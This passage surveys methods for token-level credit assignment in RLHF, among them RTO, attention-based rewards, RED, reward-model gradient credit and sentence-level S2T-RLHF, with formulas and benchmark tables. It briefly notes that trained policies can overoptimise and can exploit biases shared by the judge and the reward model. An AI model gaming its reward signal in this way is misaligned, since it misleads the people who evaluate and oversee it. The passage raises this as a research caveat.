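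The team also used the model to search for better summaries. Beam search keeps the most likely partial responses at each step. If a model is the best policy for its implied reward, searching for likely text amounts to searching for text that has a high reward and is also likely under the reference policy. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 judging 256 test prompts. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests overoptimisation.

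### Training a policy on the ratios

Zhong and colleagues use the ratios to train a second policy. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model, $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$, and then runs PPO with this reward for each token:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

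The second term is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives the score of an ordinary reward model, which stops responses from becoming extremely long or short.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where language models judge the responses. After adjustments for length and style, RTO scored 27.0 and 20.3, compared with 19.5 and 16.2 for PPO. SimPO, a method that trains directly on preferences, scored 25.5 and 14.5. The comparison with PPO also involves different reward models, because PPO used one with 8 billion parameters and RTO combined DPO with one of 1 billion. Four versions of RTO give a cleaner test of where the reward should go:

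| Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| At each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| At each token, with DPO's total subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The first three versions give a response the same total reward, so the improvement comes from where in the response the reward is placed. In the fourth, the total is the small reward model's score, yet the results barely change. DPO therefore seems to help mainly by spreading the reward over the response, and adds little information about which responses are better. RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval result with about an eighth of the data, though it needs a DPO run first.

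Zhong and colleagues prove that an idealised version of RTO approaches the best policy as comparisons accumulate, provided that the comparisons cover the responses that policy would give. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The idealised version also lowers its reward estimates where they are uncertain, and the practical version does not. The bound on the gap to the best policy contains a factor of about $e^R$, where $R$ is the largest total reward a response could have. For a response of 200 tokens, each with a reward of up to 0.1, $R$ is 20 and the factor is about 485 million.

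Lafuente-Mercado (2026) warns in *ARCA* that log-ratios can become uninformative under LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small additions to them. LoRA keeps the policy close to the reference, so the ratios are tiny. Rescaling them into shares that add up to 1 can give every token almost the same share, or magnify meaningless differences until a few tokens receive nearly all the credit. RTO does not rescale its rewards this way, and the *ARCA* experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Still, LoRA may be the cause when token-level credit fails to help a model trained with it.

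### Attention weights

Other methods derive each token's credit from the reward model itself. In a transformer, the network behind most language models, attention weights control how much information one token's representation takes from each of the others. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the response's score among its tokens in proportion to the last token's attention weights in the reward model's final layer. If a response made up of "Canberra", a full stop and an end marker scores 1.0, and the weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the token rewards are the same as the weights. The method adds almost no computation, because the reward model already computes the weights, and it doesn't require scores for unfinished text.

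Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. When the attention rewards replace the final score, each response keeps the same total reward. But the potential depends on the finished response, including tokens that the policy has not yet generated. This is a problem for PPO, which credits a token only with rewards that arrive at that token or later. If the last word spoils a response but the attention weights put the whole penalty on the first word, PPO would not penalize the last word.

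Attention weights are also never negative, so every token in a response gets a reward of the same sign, even if one of them was a mistake. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the sign itself is partly arbitrary.

The paper reports faster and more stable training, but later tests by other teams gave conflicting results. Koo and colleagues, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, found that replacing a single final reward with attention credit raised the win rate against the starting model from 48.7% to 51.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and from 57.6% to 61.4% on UltraFeedback. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite on the Nectar dataset. With Llama 3, GPT-4 preferred the starting model to the policy trained on attention credit in 52.5% of comparisons, but to the one trained with ordinary PPO in only 25.5%.

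*SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance and instead uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution over all possible teams. Here the players are segments of text. Koo and colleagues tried two related techniques, SHAP and LIME, which hide some of the tokens and measure how the score changes. These techniques work only if the scores for text with gaps are sensible. Both did better than the single final reward on the helpfulness data, with win rates of about 54%, but SHAP did worse than it on UltraFeedback, with a win rate of 53.8%.

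### Differences between partial scores

Li and colleagues' own method, RED, applies the reward model's scoring layer at every token and uses the change in score as that token's reward:

$$r_t = r(x, y_{\leq t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when "Canberra" appears, the token's reward is 0.5. The rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Each reward depends only on text the policy has already written, so this is potential-based shaping. Even badly wrong partial scores leave the best policy unchanged, though they add noise to training. RED therefore depends heavily on scores for unfinished text, which reward-model training does not control.

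Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each trained policy with its starting model. The table shows the policy's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

| Dataset | Starting model | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | LLaMA 7B | +2.0 | +39.0 |
| Nectar | Llama 3 8B | +12.5 | +13.0 |
| Nectar | Qwen2.5 7B | +6.5 | +5.0 |
| Reddit summaries | LLaMA 7B | +15.0 | +33.0 |
| Reddit summaries | Llama 3 8B | +59.5 | +57.0 |
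| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 7B | +31.0 | +44.0 |

The paper reports higher win rates in five of these six rows, but on Nectar the two newer models also lost more often. RED clearly helped the oldest model and made almost no difference for Llama 3.

RED also raised the same measure for RLOO, from +5.5 to +16.5 with LLaMA 7B on Nectar. This is odd, because RLOO normally adds up each response's rewards and compares the total with those of other responses to the same prompt. The score of the prompt alone is the same for every response and cancels in this comparison, so redistributing the reward should have no effect. The gain must come from a token-level variant of RLOO or from chance.

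### Gradients of the reward model

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, score only finished responses. They then compute how the score would change with a small change in each token's embedding at the reward model's input. This gives a rough estimate of how the score would change if another token replaced that one and the rest of the response stayed the same.

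For each token $b$ that the policy might have chosen at position $t$, let $q_b$ be its probability and $C_b$ the estimated score with that token in place, minus the average over all the candidates. If the policy actually wrote token $a$, the credit at this position is

$$d_t = \frac{q_a (1 - q_a)\, C_a - \sum_{b \neq a} q_b^2\, C_b}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards among the responses to the prompt. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the chosen one is worth 2 points more, and $\sigma$ is 1. The credit is 0.5 if the two were equally likely, but only 0.0004 if the policy was already 99% sure of its choice. The method therefore concentrates on tokens where the policy had a real choice.

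GRPO gives all $T$ tokens in a response the same advantage, $A$. The new method multiplies it by a different weight for each token:

$$w_t = T \cdot \text{softmax}_t(A\, d_t / \tau)$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. They average 1, and in the main experiments they stay between 0.25 and 4. Because they are always positive, training still reinforces an error in an above-average response, but less than it reinforces the surrounding tokens.

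The method does not need scores for unfinished text, but it uses a gradient, which describes small steps, to approximate large jumps such as changing "six" to "twelve". The method guarantees only that, if the outputs at each position could move independently, a small update with these weights would raise the estimated reward at least as much as one with equal weights. It does not guarantee that full training leads to the same best policy.

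Hu and colleagues compared the method with GRPO on four starting models, using the same number of sampled responses:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, gradient credit | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, gradient credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
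| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The base models had some supervised fine-tuning first. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, both gains are smaller than the standard deviation between training runs.

Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered the base Qwen model's AlpacaEval score to 32.6, below GRPO's, so it matters which tokens get the large weights. RED reached only 13.2 in the same set-up. GRPO has no value function that could offset errors in RED's partial scores, which may explain why RED did much worse here than with PPO.

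### Larger units than a token

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a single token is too small a unit for credit. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and their judgements are noisy. Dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens can turn quirks of the reward model into training signals.

*MA-RLHF* (2024) groups tokens into "macro actions", although the policy still writes one token at a time. Grouping leaves fewer steps between the start of the response and the final reward. When $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO multiplies the direct effect of a later reward by $\lambda$ for each step in between. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 200 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight. If each step covers five tokens, the same reward is 40 steps away and keeps 13%. Chen and colleagues object that groups defined in advance may not fit the meaning of the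 text.

S2T-RLHF first divides a response's score among its sentences. It replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the score and the sentence's embedding change. A regression turns these changes into an influence vector for each sentence. A formula based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how parties divide a joint gain, then sets each sentence's share. If two sentences affect the score in unrelated ways and one has three times as much influence, it gets 75% of the score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

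The reward model scores only complete responses, and the shares add up to the original score. But when that score is positive, every share is positive, so even a harmful sentence earns a reward. Scoring each variant with the reward model also adds computation.

In comparisons using a 9-billion-parameter policy, GPT-4o-mini chose S2T-RLHF over standard PPO about 53% of the time and PPO 36.5% of the time. It chose S2T-RLHF over *SCAR* by about 48% to 43%. The token-only version was more prone to instability early in training under aggressive settings, as expected from the argument for larger units.

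The evidence on final quality is less clear. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the token-only version did better than the sentence-only version, trailing the full method by 7 points rather than 19. A reward model used as a second judge reversed that order. In RTO's tests, moving the reward from the last token to the sentence ends produced about four fifths of the total gain on Arena-Hard, but less than half on AlpacaEval 2. Sentence-level credit can bring much of the benefit, but these results don't show that tokens are generally too small a unit for assigning credit.

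### Paying for step labels

Annotators who compare whole responses don't judge the individual steps, and no way of dividing a response's score among its tokens can recover those missing judgements. Process reward models learn from labels on individual steps instead. The model reads a problem and a partial solution, then predicts whether the latest step is right. Its training data include unfinished solutions, so its scores for them have a clear meaning.

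Labels for parts of a response take more work to collect. Someone who compares two ten-step solutions provides one label, while someone who checks every step provides up to twenty. Chan and colleagues note that this approach needs much more detailed feedback and a different reward model, and Koo and colleagues add that the feedback often has to be of high quality. *SCAR* cites two projects in which people labelled parts of responses and training worked better than with whole-response rewards.

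A program can sometimes replace the labeller. For example, a proof checker can accept or reject each line of a formal proof. Hu and colleagues also mention methods that complete a partial solution several times to estimate its chance of success. A solution with ten steps and 16 completions per step requires 160 extra responses.

Step rewards can also change which policy is best, for example by rewarding a policy for splitting a solution into trivial steps. They are hard to use for chat answers, since many contain no steps that a labeller could mark as right or wrong.

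### Which gains hold up

Gradient-based credit has the strongest evidence at nearly equal compute. It used 5.7–9.1% more GPU time than GRPO. In that extra time, GRPO could have made only 14 to 23 updates beyond its 250, which would probably not close a 12-point gap.

Human judges also favoured gradient credit. Seven people compared answers to 120 prompts from four policies trained from the base Qwen model. The policy with gradient credit got the most votes on 65% of the prompts, compared with 17% for GRPO, 15% for another gradient method and 3% for RED. These percentages may exaggerate the difference in quality, because a policy can win a prompt even if most judges only slightly prefer its answer.

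Hu and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods, so GRPO might improve with settings tuned for it. Their runs, with 2,000 prompts, were also too short to tell whether a policy ends up better or only learns faster.

RTO provides good evidence that the placement of rewards matters, but its reinforcement-learning baseline was PPO. PPO was also the main baseline for attention credit and S2T-RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues improved considerably on PPO by replacing it with RLOO, without any token credit. Some of the token-level methods' gains over PPO may therefore disappear against a well-tuned response-level method.

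Except on those 120 prompts, all the preference results above come from language models or reward models acting as judges. A judge may share biases with the reward model used in training, and a policy that exploits those biases would then look better than it is. The policies were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Some gains were smaller when the starting model was stronger. RED made little difference with Llama 3, and gradient credit added about a point to the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Token credit may have less to correct in a well-trained model because its updates are already less noisy. But the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model still gained 5.5 points on AlpacaEval.
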